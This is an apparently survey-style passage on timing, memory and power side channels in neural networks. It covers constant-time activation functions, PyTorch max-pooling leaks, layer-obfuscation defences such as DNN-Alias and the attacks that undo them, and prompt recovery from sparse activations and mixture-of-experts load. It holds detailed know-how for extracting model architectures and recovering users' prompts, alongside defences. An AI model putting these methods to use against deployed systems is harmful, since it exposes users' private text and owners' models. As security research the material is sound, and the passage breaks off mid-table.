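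A fault in a dummy token leaves the answer unchanged, which is the same weakness that dummy multiplications have. To exploit it, an attacker would have to disturb the hardware at a chosen moment, which remote clients and most other tenants of a cloud server cannot do. Compilers and processors are a more immediate concern. For example, constant-time activation functions, which replace the variable-time steps between a network's layers, depend on both the compiler and the processor, just as cryptographic code does.

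The counting argument for bucketing also applies to expert load. In the earlier example, with 8 tokens and 2 of 4 experts per token, 489 different sets of loads are possible, so an observer can learn at most 8.9 bits about the prompt from one layer's loads. If the software pads every expert to the load of the busiest one, the observer sees only one of five possible values, from 4 to 8, and learns at most 2.3 bits per layer. The limits for separate layers add up.

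## Constant-time operations inside neural networks, 2018 to 2026

A neural network computes its layers one after another, so a deeper network usually takes longer to run. In *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels*, Duddu, Samanta and colleagues (2018) used this to estimate the number of layers in networks that they could query but not inspect. They timed 100 networks of known depth on one type of processor and fitted statistical models to predict depth from running time. For three test networks with 9, 11 and 13 layers, their best model predicted 8.8, 10.15 and 12.8. The team rounded these up and got all three depths right, but rounding to the nearest whole number would have given 10 layers for the 11-layer network.

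Running time is an imprecise signal of depth because wide layers also take time. In the team's data, one version of VGG16, a 16-layer image network, took 0.86 seconds, while a version of the deeper VGG19 took 0.55. Knowing the depth still narrowed the search for a substitute network enough that the team's copies came within five percentage points of the originals' accuracy. The team suggested hiding the depth with dummy computations and dummy layers, but warned that the added delay could be a problem in real-time systems. DNN-Alias, a later defence, adds computation to make the layers look alike.

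Dummy layers protect the owner's architecture. They do nothing for the user if a single operation takes longer for some inputs than for others.

### Multiplication and ReLU on microcontrollers

Cheap microcontrollers often have no hardware for floating-point arithmetic, so they do it in software, and the running time depends on the numbers. Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021), in *Leaky Nets*, studied this on three small processors. On the ATmega328P, the chip in the Arduino Uno, the time for a multiplication varied with the mantissas of both numbers (the mantissa of $1.32 \times 2^{-1}$ is 1.32). ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, ran faster for positive inputs than for negative ones.

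The team read the duration of each operation from a power trace and used these durations to recover all the weights of a two-layer digit-recognition network to within 1%. In separate tests on the same chip, they reconstructed input images exactly.

Their balanced multiplication gives all the numbers in a layer the same exponent. For example, the program stores the weights $1.5 \times 2^0$ and $-1.2 \times 2^{-1}$ as 1.5 and −0.6 in a fixed-point format, so it no longer has to normalise each result. A weight takes three bytes instead of four, and very small weights lose some precision. The change had very different effects on the three chips:

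| Clock cycles | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ATmega328P, one multiplication | 147.6 on average | 300 |
| ATmega328P, 25 multiplications and additions | 6,828 | 8,541 |
| ARM Cortex-M0+, 25 multiplications and additions | 8,406 | 2,258 |
| RISC-V chip, 25 multiplications and additions | 7,530 | 209 |

On the 8-bit ATmega328P, a multiplication takes twice as long, but additions become much simpler, so the total time rises by only 25%. The other two chips have a single-cycle 32-bit integer multiplier that the new format can use. The balanced version is nearly 4 times as fast on one and 36 times as fast on the other.

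The balanced ReLU uses a mask. For an 8-bit number $p$, it computes

$$\text{out} = \sim(p \gg 7)\ \&\ p$$

The first bit of $p$ is 1 if the number is negative. The shift copies this bit into all eight positions and the $\sim$ inverts them, which gives eight 0s for a negative number and eight 1s for a positive one. A bitwise AND of this mask with $p$ turns −123 into 0 and leaves 123 unchanged. This version is slower than the original for fixed-point numbers but faster for floating-point ones, where it avoids a slow comparison.

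The mask hides the sign of the number from timing measurements but not from power measurements. Eight 1s and eight 0s draw different amounts of power, and Welch's $t$ for the difference passed the usual threshold of 4.5 after about 25 measurements. A statistical power attack on the balanced multiplication also revealed the sign and size of a weight. Coron had found the same limitation in double-and-add-always.

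### Max-pooling in PyTorch

Large software libraries can have the same kind of flaw. Max-pooling, a standard step in image networks, slides a small window over a grid of numbers and keeps the largest number in each window. PyTorch, a machine-learning library developed by Meta, did this on ordinary processors by scanning each window and updating a stored maximum whenever it found a larger number. A window containing 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order required four updates, while the same numbers in reverse order required only one.

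Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks*, found that these updates in max-pooling layers reveal the class of a network's input image. They tested a small network on photographs from ten classes, which form 45 pairs. The total running time distinguished 43 of the pairs, and the separate timings of the two max-pooling layers distinguished 45 and 44. The timings of average-pooling layers, which perform the same additions for any input, distinguished fewer than half.

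A classifier trained on the total times named the right class 99.35% of the time, but each example it was given summarised 100 pictures from one class, with each picture timed 500 times. A single timing of a single picture would reveal far less. Training the network with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to protect the training data, barely changed the classifier's accuracy.

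The fix replaces the conditional update with an unconditional one. In simplified form, the program does this for each number in the window:

```
tmp[0] = val
tmp[1] = maxval
maxval = tmp[val < maxval]
```

The comparison in the last line equals 1 if the stored maximum is larger and 0 otherwise, so it picks the right entry. The code now makes an assignment for every number, even if the maximum stays the same. With this change, 25 and 16 pairs of classes remained distinguishable in the two layers, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Some of the remaining pairs may be noise, because the team counted a pair as distinguishable if one class was slower in slightly more than half of the repeated runs.

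This code would break the strict constant-time rule because the comparison now selects a memory address. The two entries normally share a cache line, but the CacheBleed attack recovered a key from code that relied on that same protection. Meta accepted the report as valid in February 2022 but judged it too minor for a reward.

### Random delays as an alternative

Sigmoid and tanh are activation functions that squeeze any number into the range from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1, respectively. Both involve exponentials, so they take much longer than ReLU, and the time varies with the input. An observer can therefore learn something about the input and which function the network uses. Breier, Jap and colleagues (2023), in *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks*, tried to hide both with random delays. On a 32-bit microcontroller without the delays,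 ReLU took 0.02 milliseconds on average, sigmoid 0.45 and tanh 0.52. With the delays, the averages were 6.31, 6.72 and 6.81 milliseconds, and single runs took about 3 to 10 milliseconds. The team estimated the overhead at roughly 3% to 11% for a neuron with 4,096 inputs, since multiplications and additions take up most of the time.

The defence passed Welch's $t$ test on 5,000 timings of a fixed input and 5,000 of random inputs. However, this test only compares inputs to the same function, and ReLU and tanh still differed by 0.5 milliseconds on average. That difference would give a $t$ value above 4.5 over the 2,000 runs of each function that the team reported, even with the widest spread that the fastest and slowest times allow.

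Three years later, the same four researchers and three others broke this kind of defence. In *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*, Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026) added random delays to ReLU, sigmoid and tanh and recorded 10,000 timings of each. They summarised each set as a bell curve, called a template, and compared new timings with the three templates. After about 2,000 timings, the correct function's template was clearly the best match in every case. The attack identifies the activation function but does not recover the input.

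It works because the delays have the same distribution for every function, so they raise all the averages by about the same amount. Tanh took 4.66 microseconds longer than ReLU without the delays and 4.56 microseconds longer with them. By the earlier formula for Welch's $t$, about 140 timings of each function are enough to detect the difference between ReLU and sigmoid.

Randomly skipping work has a related weakness. *Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) attacked a defence that randomly skips some of the less important multiplications in each run. Skipped and executed multiplications looked different in a power trace, so the team could sort them and realign the traces. They recovered 24 of the 25 important weights they targeted, compared with 3 without sorting.

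### Activation functions that always take 108 cycles

Tyvodar and colleagues then built activation functions that all take the same time for every input. The functions were ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and two smoother relatives of ReLU (GELU and Swish). They tested them on a board with an ARM Cortex-M4 processor with floating-point hardware, running at 84 MHz.

Their main building block is a Padé approximation, which is one polynomial divided by another. For tanh, written with whole numbers, it is

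$$R(x) = x \cdot \frac{135135 + 17325x^2 + 378x^4 + x^6}{135135 + 62370x^2 + 3150x^4 + 28x^6}$$

At $x = 1$ this gives 0.761594, which matches tanh to six decimal places. The program does the same additions, multiplications and single division for every $x$. The other functions reuse the formula. Sigmoid is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\tanh(x/2)$, Swish is $x$ times sigmoid, and a common approximation of GELU also contains a tanh.

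The formula becomes inaccurate far from zero, where tanh is almost exactly 1 or −1, so the program uses those values when $x$ is above 4.97 or below −4.97. At these thresholds, the formula and the constant are equally far from the true value. The program prepares both answers and selects one with a mask, as constant-time cryptographic code does, whereas an ordinary program would branch.

ReLU needs almost no computation, so the team added dummy arithmetic. The program evaluates the tanh formula, discards the result and returns the ordinary ReLU value. A few instructions that do nothing fill the remaining cycles. The team did not fill the whole gap with these instructions because a long run of them looks unlike real computation and could create a recognisable pattern.

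The table compares the results with the original functions, which used the standard mathematical library where they needed it.

| Function | Original cycles, average (range) | Balanced cycles | Largest reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 9 (always 9) | 108 | none |
| Sigmoid | 161 (121–212) | 108 | 0.00005 |
| Tanh | 157 (122–225) | 108 | 0.00009 |
| GELU | 103 (96–503) | 108 | 0.0004 |
| Swish | 174 (134–235) | 108 | 0.0011 |

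Every balanced function took exactly 108 cycles for all whole-number inputs from −500 to 500, with five runs of each. When the team balanced only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, each function took 88 cycles, and these versions also ran in constant time on a much finer grid of inputs between −8 and 8.

Testing only whole numbers understates the program's maximum error for Swish. The program returns $x$ itself for inputs above 8, so the reported maximum of 0.0011 comes from an input of 9. Just above 8, the error is about 0.0027, which is only 0.03% of the output.

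Balancing made sigmoid, tanh and Swish about a third faster on average, because it replaced the library's exponentials with a faster formula that an unprotected program could also use. ReLU became 12 times slower. Its running time had never depended on the input, so the extra 99 cycles only hide which function the network uses, and a developer whose architecture is public could leave them out. Even with the extra cycles, a neuron with 4,096 inputs slows down by less than 3%, because it already needs at least one cycle per input to multiply and add.

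The compiler again caused problems. It turned a plain conditional expression for ReLU into branch-free code, but the same style of code in the other functions produced variable timing, so the team wrote explicit masks. They checked the compiled code at three optimisation levels and warned that whole-program optimisation could undo the protection. They studied power leaks in less depth. Their masks are all ones or all zeros, like the mask in the balanced ReLU from *Leaky Nets*, so they may well leak through power in the same way.

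### What happens when a network skips zeros

Most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which in its dense form already does the same amount of work whatever the data, because the program multiplies every input by every weight, even when the input is zero. Skipping the zeros saves time but makes the work depend on the data. Maji and colleagues showed this on a small scale with a network that skips them. Its timing distinguished blank pixels from the others, which was enough to make out handwritten digits.

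Language models contain many zeros too. After the attention step, each layer passes a token through a large set of neurons. Neuron $i$ produces a number $a_i$, and the layer multiplies it by that neuron's list of output weights $d_i$ and adds everything up:

$$y = \sum_i a_i d_i$$

If the activation function is ReLU, most of the $a_i$ are zero for any given token. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined ReLU-type models and found that a neuron was active for between 1.5% and 26% of tokens on average, depending on the model. Programs such as PowerInfer use this to skip reading $d_i$ when $a_i$ is zero. Anyone who can see which weights the program reads then knows which neurons are active, and the active neurons depend on the token.

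Jo and colleagues tested this on PowerInfer inside a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX, the trusted execution environment that TDXRay had also attacked. The host still manages the virtual machine's memory in pages of 4 kilobytes and can detect when the machine accesses a particular page. In Llama-2-7b, one of the five models tested, each neuron's output weights fill two whole pages. The host can therefore tell whether a neuron was active for a token without observing the value of $a_i$.

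These yes-or-no observations were enough to recover the text. The team monitored 100 neurons in the first layer, at most 0.028% of all such neurons in the model, and compared the patterns with those the publicly available weights produce for known tokens. When several tokens matched, they chose the one to which the model assigned the highest probability of coming next. The reconstructed prompts and answers scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original text that runs from 0 to 1, for every model and dataset. Monitoring slowed the model by only 3.7% to 7.2%, so the user might not notice.

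Two of the models, Llama-2-7b and Gemma-7b, use activation functions that rarely produce exact zeros. The team had PowerInfer drop the smallest half of the values in each layer, as some efficiency methods do, and the attack worked on these models too. A dense version of either model would not have had this leak.

Private fine-tuning gave little protection. When the team adapted the models with extra weights that the attacker did not have, four of the five still scored at least 0.98 with 200 monitored neurons. The team also moved the most active half of the neurons to a graphics processor, where the host could not observe them. The attacker still recovered text perfectly from three models by monitoring 50 of the remaining neurons, but the score for OPT-6.7b, the model with the fewest active neurons, fell to 0.03 even with 400 monitored.

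Switching the optimisation off restores equal work and closes this channel, but gives up a speed-up of up to twofold. Shuffling the weights within an encrypted model file has less overhead and keeps the host from knowing which page belongs to which neuron. However, the shuffled order stays the same between requests, so an attacker who can send their own prompts could learn it. Oblivious RAM would keep changing the order, with more overhead, but the program would also need dummy reads to hide how many neurons are active for each token.

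## Making a network's layers look alike, 2020 to 2023

Constant-time operations hide the values inside a layer, but not what kind of layer is running. A layer that multiplies large matrices takes longer and reads more memory than one that only replaces negative numbers with zero, so timing and memory measurements vary with the network's design. Duddu and colleagues had used total running time to estimate how many layers a network has. By 2020, attackers were also measuring each layer separately and recovering the layers' types and order. Several defences then tried to disguise the layers or reduce the differences between them.

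### DeepSniffer and the layer error rate

A graphics processor runs a network as a series of small programs called kernels, one or more for each layer. In *DeepSniffer*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2020) recorded how long each kernel took and how much data it read from and wrote to memory. They considered two attackers, both with physical access to the machine. One picks up electromagnetic signals, and the other taps the wires to the memory and also sees the addresses. Encrypting the data stops neither, because the attack doesn't use the data's contents. In their experiments, the team took the measurements from the processor's own performance counters, which are probably less noisy than a probe's readings.

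A single kernel is hard to identify in isolation. A classifier that looked at one kernel at a time got about 30% of them wrong on average, and more than half in deeper networks. But layers often follow a predictable order. For example, a fully connected layer, which links every input to every output, rarely comes straight after a convolution, which slides small filters over an image. Hu and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from speech recognition, where a program uses the surrounding sounds to work out an unclear one. They generated 8,500 random networks and trained their model on 80% of them. Using layer order cut the error rate by about two-thirds.

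They measured the error with the layer error rate (LER):

$$\text{LER} = \frac{ED(L, L^*)}{|L^*|}$$

Here $L$ is the extracted sequence of layers, $L^*$ is the true sequence, and $|L^*|$ is its length. $ED$ is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. If a network has five layers and the attacker misses one, the LER is 1/5, or 0.2. DeepSniffer had an LER of 0.017 on VGG19, 0.040 on ResNet34 and 0.144 on NASNet, whose layers have more complicated connections. Random noise of up to 30% in the measurements only raised the average LER from 0.08 to 0.16.

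Later papers treat an LER of about 1 or more as secure. An attacker who submits an empty list scores exactly 1, but an attacker who has learned a lot about the network can also score that high. Suppose the attacker finds all five layers in the right order, plus seven that are not in the original. The LER is 7/5, or 1.4, but the attacker only has to work out which layers to delete.

To find out how the layers connect, the team checked which kernels read data that earlier kernels had written. They estimated each layer's size from the amount of data that passed through the ReLU steps.

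Knowing the architecture made it easier to create adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. An attacker who can't see inside the target usually trains substitute networks, designs images that those networks misclassify, and hopes the target will misclassify them too. When the target was ResNet18, images designed using substitutes from other families of networks produced the intended wrong answer 14.6% to 25.5% of the time. The rate rose to 43% with other ResNets as substitutes, and to 75.9% with substitutes that had the extracted architecture.

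### NeurObfuscator and NeuroUnlock

The first defence made purely in software came a year later. *NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) presented a tool that rewrites a network to compute the same answers with a different set of layers. The tool can split a layer, add one that copies its input or outputs only zeros, or stop the compiler from merging small steps into a neighbouring layer. Four other changes disguise a layer's size. In one test, a layer with 64 input and 128 output channels looked like one with 207 and 93, and took only 2% longer to run.

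Most of these changes slow the affected layer considerably. Splitting a convolution in two added 21% to 27% to its running time, a copying layer added 39% to 89%, and a zero layer added 70% to 130%. The tool therefore changes only some layers, searching for the combination that gives DeepSniffer-style predictors the highest LER within a set limit on running time. For ResNet-18 it reached an LER of 2.44, or 44 edits for an 18-layer network, while adding only 2% to the running time.

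The predictors were trained on ordinary networks, so the search favoured any disguise that differed from their training data. Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroUnlock*, assumed that the attacker also has the obfuscation tool, which is realistic because Li and colleagues had published the code. They disguised 2,000 random networks and extracted the disguised layer sequences from the traces. They then trained a translation model to turn each disguised sequence back into the original, treating each layer as a word. The LER fell from 0.62 to 0.2 on 200 networks left out of training, and from 0.64 to 0.31 on four standard image networks (VGG-11, VGG-13, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32).

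The translation worked because NeurObfuscator's choices followed a pattern. To show this, the team wrote a randomised tool called ReDLock, which decides at random whether to apply each type of change to each layer. It generates 20 versions of the network and keeps the one with the highest LER. On random networks, NeuroUnlock reduced the LER only from 0.74 to 0.6. But ReDLock doubled the running time of the standard networks, while NeurObfuscator added 37%.

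Zhou, Ren and Xu (2022), in *ObfuNAS*, objected to making architectural difference the goal of a disguise. An attacker wants a network that works well and may not care whether it matches the victim's. In their example, the victim's network classified 77.2% of test images correctly, while an attacker who extracted the disguised architecture and trained it from scratch would get 93.02%. The example is a little artificial, since few people would want to steal the weaker network. Their tool looks for disguises that are harder to train than the original, but it lowered the attacker's accuracy by at most 2.6%, which may not deter an attacker.

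### How DNN-Alias balances the layers

Four of NeuroUnlock's five authors then tried balancing. *DNN-Alias* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2023) argues that attacks like DeepSniffer succeed because each type of layer has its own recognisable combination of running time and memory traffic. The tool therefore tries to make the layers resemble each other, without reference to any particular attacker. It uses three of NeurObfuscator's changes, none of which affects the network's output.

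The first is splitting a layer. A convolution applies a set of filters $W$ to an input $X$, and each filter produces one output channel. If $U$ is the first half of the filters and $V$ is the second half, then

$$W * X = (U * X)\ \|\ (V * X)$$

where $*$ is convolution and $\|$ means placing the two sets of channels side by side. The output is unchanged because each filter works independently of the others. The tool can also split the input channels into two halves, $A$ and $B$, and divide each filter to match:

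$$W * X = (U * A) + (V * B)$$

Splitting works because a filter adds up contributions from all its input channels, and the program can add them in two groups. For instance, $1 \cdot 5 + 2 \cdot 6 + 3 \cdot 7 + 4 \cdot 8$ is 70, and the first two terms add up to 17 and the last two to 53, which also makes 70. The network uses both halves, so splitting adds no dummy arithmetic, though running two kernels instead of one takes extra time.

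The second change is adding a zero layer, which the paper calls layer skipping. The tool places an extra convolution, with all its weights set to zero, next to an existing connection and adds the two outputs. If $\sigma$ is the activation function,

$$\sigma(X) + \sigma(0 * X) = \sigma(X)$$

This is all dummy work. The equation holds for ReLU, which maps 0 to 0, but would fail for sigmoid, which maps 0 to 0.5.

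The third change is adding an identity layer, which the paper calls layer deepening. This is a convolution $I$ that copies every channel to itself. Each filter has a 1 at its centre for the matching channel and zeros everywhere else. The tool inserts it after an activation function, and another activation follows:

$$\sigma(I * \sigma(X)) = \sigma(\sigma(X)) = \sigma(X)$$

ReLU doesn't change zero or positive numbers, so applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. Batch normalisation, a rescaling step in many image networks, doesn't have this property, so the tool has to insert the identity layer before it.

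To decide which layers to change, the tool measures how much the kernels differ in clock cycles, memory reads and memory writes. For each of these features $f$, it takes the values $x_{f,1}, \dots, x_{f,K}$ from the network's $K$ kernels and computes their standard deviation:

$$s_f = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(x_{f,i}-\bar{x}_f\right)^2}$$

It then looks for the set of changes $S$ with the lowest total deviation that keeps the running time $T$ within a budget:

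$$\min_S \sum_f s_f(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad T \le (1+B)\,T^*$$

$T^*$ is the original running time, and $B$ is the extra time the owner will accept, such as 0.2 for 20%.

Suppose a network has two layers that take 40 and 20 units of time, with a standard deviation of 14.1. If splitting has no overhead, halving the longer layer gives three kernels of 20 units each and a deviation of zero. Halving both layers gives kernels of 20, 20, 10 and 10 units, which lowers the deviation to 5.8, although the longer kernels still take twice as long as the shorter ones. The deviation can therefore fall because the kernels are smaller, even if they are not much more alike. Dividing the deviation by the average would remove most of this effect. The sum also adds clock cycles to memory traffic, so the feature with the largest numbers counts most.

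The tool can't try every combination, so it uses a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It starts with 16 versions of the network, each with random changes. It runs every version on the graphics processor, scores it and keeps the better half. To replace the other half, it combines parts of two remaining versions' lists of changes and adds random changes. In the ResNet-20 example, the score settled after 20 generations, or 320 versions. Ahmadi and colleagues say the method suits any hardware because nobody has to profile the device in advance. However, the scores come from runs on a particular device, and the team tested only one model of graphics card, the Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti.

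The formula for the score, where lower is better, has a more serious problem:

$$\text{Fitness} = \sum_f s_f(S) \cdot \left(\frac{T-(1+B)\,T^*}{T^*}\right)^2$$

The second factor is meant to keep the running time near the budget, but it is zero when the running time equals the budget. The whole score is then zero, however unbalanced the layers are. For example, for a network that originally ran in 10 milliseconds, with a 20% overhead budget, a badly balanced version with a total deviation of 80,000 that takes 12.01 milliseconds scores 0.08. A well-balanced version with a deviation of 1,000 that takes 11 milliseconds scores 10 and ranks worse, even though it is also faster.

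NeurObfuscator's formula avoids this by dividing the LER by the same squared term plus a small constant, so a higher LER still gives a better score when the running time equals the budget. The DNN-Alias code may differ from the printed formula, because the paper's outline doesn't specify how the algorithm scales the score for the budget. In the one example the team published in detail, the search did reduce the differences between layers.

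### How well DNN-Alias worked

In that example, ResNet-20, the standard deviation of the kernels' running times fell by 32%, from 80,320.6 to 54,447.6 cycles, so the running times were approximately balanced at best.

The team then attacked protected networks with a DeepSniffer-style predictor trained on 5,000 random networks. Without protection, the average LER on the four standard networks was 0.05, so the attacker recovered them almost perfectly. With DNN-Alias, it rose to about 1.8. Raising the time budget from 20% to 60% increased the LER only from 1.7 to 1.96.

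On 700 random networks with a 20% budget, the LER ranged from 0.3, at which the attacker recovered most of the network, to 3.5. The team summarised these results with a regression forecast of 1.2, compared with averages of 0.62 for NeurObfuscator and 0.73 for ReDLock. A good average does not protect the owner of a network at the low end of the range, but that owner could run the same attack before releasing the network and search again if the LER is too low.

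The table compares the three tools. The figures for NeurObfuscator and ReDLock come from the NeuroUnlock paper, so the settings may not match exactly.

| | NeurObfuscator | ReDLock | DNN-Alias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LER on four standard networks | 0.64 | 0.74 | 1.8 |
| LER after NeuroUnlock | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.9 or 1.1 |
| Adversarial examples that fool VGG-11 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| The same, after NeuroUnlock | 51.7% | 40% | 51% |

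The DNN-Alias paper gives the LER after NeuroUnlock as 1.1 in its introduction and 0.9 in its results. Only the first figure meets the team's target of an LER above 1.

The average LER between the original networks and their balanced versions was only 0.1, or about one edit for every ten layers. Ahmadi and colleagues present this as a strength, since small changes add little overhead. But an attacker who read the balanced network correctly would also have almost the whole original architecture. The protection, measured as an LER of 1.8, must therefore come mostly from the predictor's errors on the balanced traces.

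An attacker could respond by training a new predictor on balanced networks, but the paper doesn't describe testing this. Its list of what the attacker has omits the obfuscation tool, which NeuroUnlock needs, and it doesn't mention retraining NeuroUnlock's translation model on networks balanced by DNN-Alias. If the team used the old model, they tested DNN-Alias against an attack built to undo a different tool. Retraining wouldn't help if all the layers looked the same, but two-thirds of the variation remains, so it would probably help a good deal.

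The results for adversarial examples are weaker than the LER suggests. After NeuroUnlock, 51% of the examples fooled the target, about the same as with NeurObfuscator and more than with ReDLock. The team called the attack "still ineffective", which is hard to accept when it works half the time. Attackers could do better without any side channel by using a substitute based on ResNet-34, a public architecture, which succeeded 88% of the time. The team replied that an attacker wouldn't know which public architecture to choose, and substitutes based on two others succeeded only 14% and 48% of the time, but trying all three is much easier than measuring a graphics processor.

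The evidence for DNN-Alias is stronger when it is judged as protection against copying. The team trained a network with the architecture the predictor extracted from the balanced VGG-11, and this copy failed to learn. After the team applied NeuroUnlock, the copy did learn, but its accuracy was about 10% below the original's.

On average, memory read time rose by 13% and write time by 40%, while computation time fell by 25%. The fall is surprising, because Li and colleagues had found that each of the tool's changes made a layer slower. This may be because the figure is an average per kernel, which would fall when the tool splits large kernels into smaller ones.

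### Attacks on related defences

Nobody seems to have published an attack aimed specifically at DNN-Alias, but *NeuroPlug* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024) reports breaking three similar defences, NeurObfuscator, ObfuNAS and DNNCloak, by observing memory traffic on a specialised AI chip. An attacker can average out random noise over repeated runs, but has to subtract any fixed amount of dummy traffic. In the paper's example, this amount was 22,400 for the first layer of VGG16, and an insider could leak it. The attacker can also use known designs to rule out wrong guesses, because layer sizes are usually multiples of square numbers. The attacks needed at most 60,000 runs, which Shrivastava and Sarangi estimated would take no more than 8 to 10 hours on a real chip. They found that splitting and merging layers only moderately increased the number of architectures an attacker had to consider.

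DNN-Alias may also leave the connections between layers exposed. *SparseLock* (2023) points out that NeurObfuscator doesn't hide how much memory traffic occurs between writing data and reading it back. DNN-Alias makes the same kinds of changes as NeurObfuscator and measures only the amount of work in each kernel. An attacker who sees memory addresses could notice that two kernels read the same input and that the next layer reads both their outputs, and conclude that the kernels are halves of one layer.

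Changes in a graphics processor's power and temperature may also reveal an architecture. *Energon* (2025) describes an attack that uses them against transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and requires only an ordinary user account. The attack identified the model family with more than 89% accuracy on average, and classified details such as the configuration of layers and attention heads with 100% accuracy. A transformer's main layers look alike even without balancing, but an observer can still count them, as with the Llama model on the Raspberry Pi.

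Developers still use these techniques. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) adds, splits and merges layers to protect models on users' devices, where an attacker who extracts one copy can attack every device that runs the same model. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) rates hiding the architecture as particularly effective for proprietary designs, though this may add more overhead than other defences.

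### Why balanced layers don't protect a prompt

DNN-Alias evens out the layers of one network within a single run, which protects the owner's fixed architecture but not the user's input. In the earlier mixture-of-experts example, every layer could do the same total work for every 8-token prompt, but the four experts might receive 7, 5, 3 and 1 tokens for one prompt and 4 each for another. Ding and colleagues exploited this kind of difference to recover users' text.

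## Expert load as a leak of users' prompts, 2024 to 2026

Developers of MoE models already try to keep expert load even, for reasons unrelated to privacy. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that an expert the router chooses often early in training receives more updates than the others, until a few experts dominate the layer and the rest are largely redundant. Uneven load also slows the model. Large models spread their experts over many processors, and a layer can't finish until the processor with the most tokens does.

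### Balancing losses and bias adjustment

The older method adds a penalty, called a balancing loss, to the quantity that training minimises. Its usual form is

$$L_{\text{bal}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of assignments that went to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability the router gave it. In the earlier example, the four experts had loads of 7, 5, 3 and 1. If the router's average probabilities match these shares, the loss is 1.31, compared with 1 for an even split. Training can't adjust a count gradually, but it can adjust a probability, and the formula lowers the probabilities of the busiest experts most strongly.

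The penalty competes with the model's main task of predicting text. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes that a stronger penalty makes the load more uniform but can harm the main task when it conflicts with the experts' specialisation. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, therefore replaced it with a number $b_i$, called a bias, for each expert. The router picks the experts with the highest sums of score and bias, but still uses the original scores to weight their outputs. After each training batch, the program counts the tokens $c_i$ that each expert received and compares them with the average $\bar{c}$:

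$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \text{sign}(\bar{c} - c_i)$$

The team set the step $u$ to 0.001. With loads of 7, 5, 3 and 1, the average is 4, so experts 1 and 2 each lose 0.001 and experts 3 and 4 each gain 0.001.

To measure imbalance, the team calculated how far the busiest expert's load exceeds the average, as a fraction of the average. In the example this is (7 − 4)/4, or 0.75. Over a whole validation set, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.52 when trained with the penalty and 0.04 when trained with biases. The version trained with biases was also slightly better at predicting text.

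DeepSeek used this method for its V3 model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company kept a very weak penalty for imbalance within a single text, with a coefficient of 0.0001, and stopped adjusting the biases for the last 500 billion tokens of pre-training. A fixed bias shifts an expert's score by the same amount for every prompt, so it can't cancel out differences between prompts.

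### Why an even average doesn't protect a prompt

Suppose one prompt gives the four experts loads of 7, 5, 3 and 1, and another gives them 1, 3, 5 and 7. Every expert has processed 8 tokens in total, so the imbalance over both prompts is zero. But anyone who sees the loads for either prompt can tell which of the two it was. Equal totals fall well short of exact balance, but they are all that developers need.

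Developers have also found that forcing each text to use all experts equally makes the model worse. Qiu and colleagues observed that most training software calculated the balancing loss over a micro-batch, the handful of texts that one processor handles at a time. A micro-batch may contain only computer code, and the loss then pushes the model to spread that code evenly over all the experts. When they instead calculated the loss over the global batch, which mixes hundreds of texts on different subjects, a 15-billion-parameter model's score on a school mathematics test rose from 48.1 to 54.3.

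Global balancing also made the experts more specialised. With micro-batch balancing, no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics, while with global balancing many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. A control experiment showed that the variety of texts mattered more than their number. When the team calculated the balancing loss on a random micro-batch-sized sample of the global batch, the model predicted text almost as well as with the full global batch.

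DeepSeek's report similarly says that balancing over a batch "does not enforce in-domain balance on each sequence", and presents this as an advantage because experts can specialise. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) calls specialisation an expected outcome of training in current mainstream designs, and gives Qwen3 as an example of global balancing and DeepSeek-V3 of bias adjustment. Both methods probably make a prompt's load more revealing than strict balancing within each text would.

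Some balancing applies to devices rather than individual experts. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when several experts share a device, their loads can differ as long as the totals for the devices are close. Load also remains uneven when companies run these models for users. *vExpert* (2026) measured DeepSeek-V3.1 on a cluster of H100 processors with a batch size of 256, and found that the load distribution varied between layers and between steps.

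Expert-choice routing gives every expert exactly the same number of tokens, because each expert picks a fixed number of tokens instead of each token picking its experts. Wang and colleagues rejected it for language models because whether an expert picks a token depends on later tokens. During training, the model could learn to identify the next token from these choices instead of predicting it. They calculated that a nine-layer model with 16 experts, two of them active per token on average, could leak more than 50 bits per token this way, enough to identify the next token.

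When a server processes several users' prompts together, the same dependence can connect one user's tokens to another's. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 attack in which Yona and colleagues recovered other users' prompts by exploiting how expert-choice routing handles ties. Expert-choice routing gives every expert the same load, so the attack did not depend on load differences.

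### What MoEcho's four channels observe

Most language models let tokens choose experts. In August 2025, Ding and colleagues showed that hardware can expose those choices. They tested three language models and one model that also accepts images.

| Model | Parameters (active per token) | Experts per MoE layer | Balancing loss in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 Lite | 16.4 billion (2.8 billion) | 64 | yes |
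| Qwen1.5-MoE | 14.3 billion (2.7 billion) | 60 | yes |
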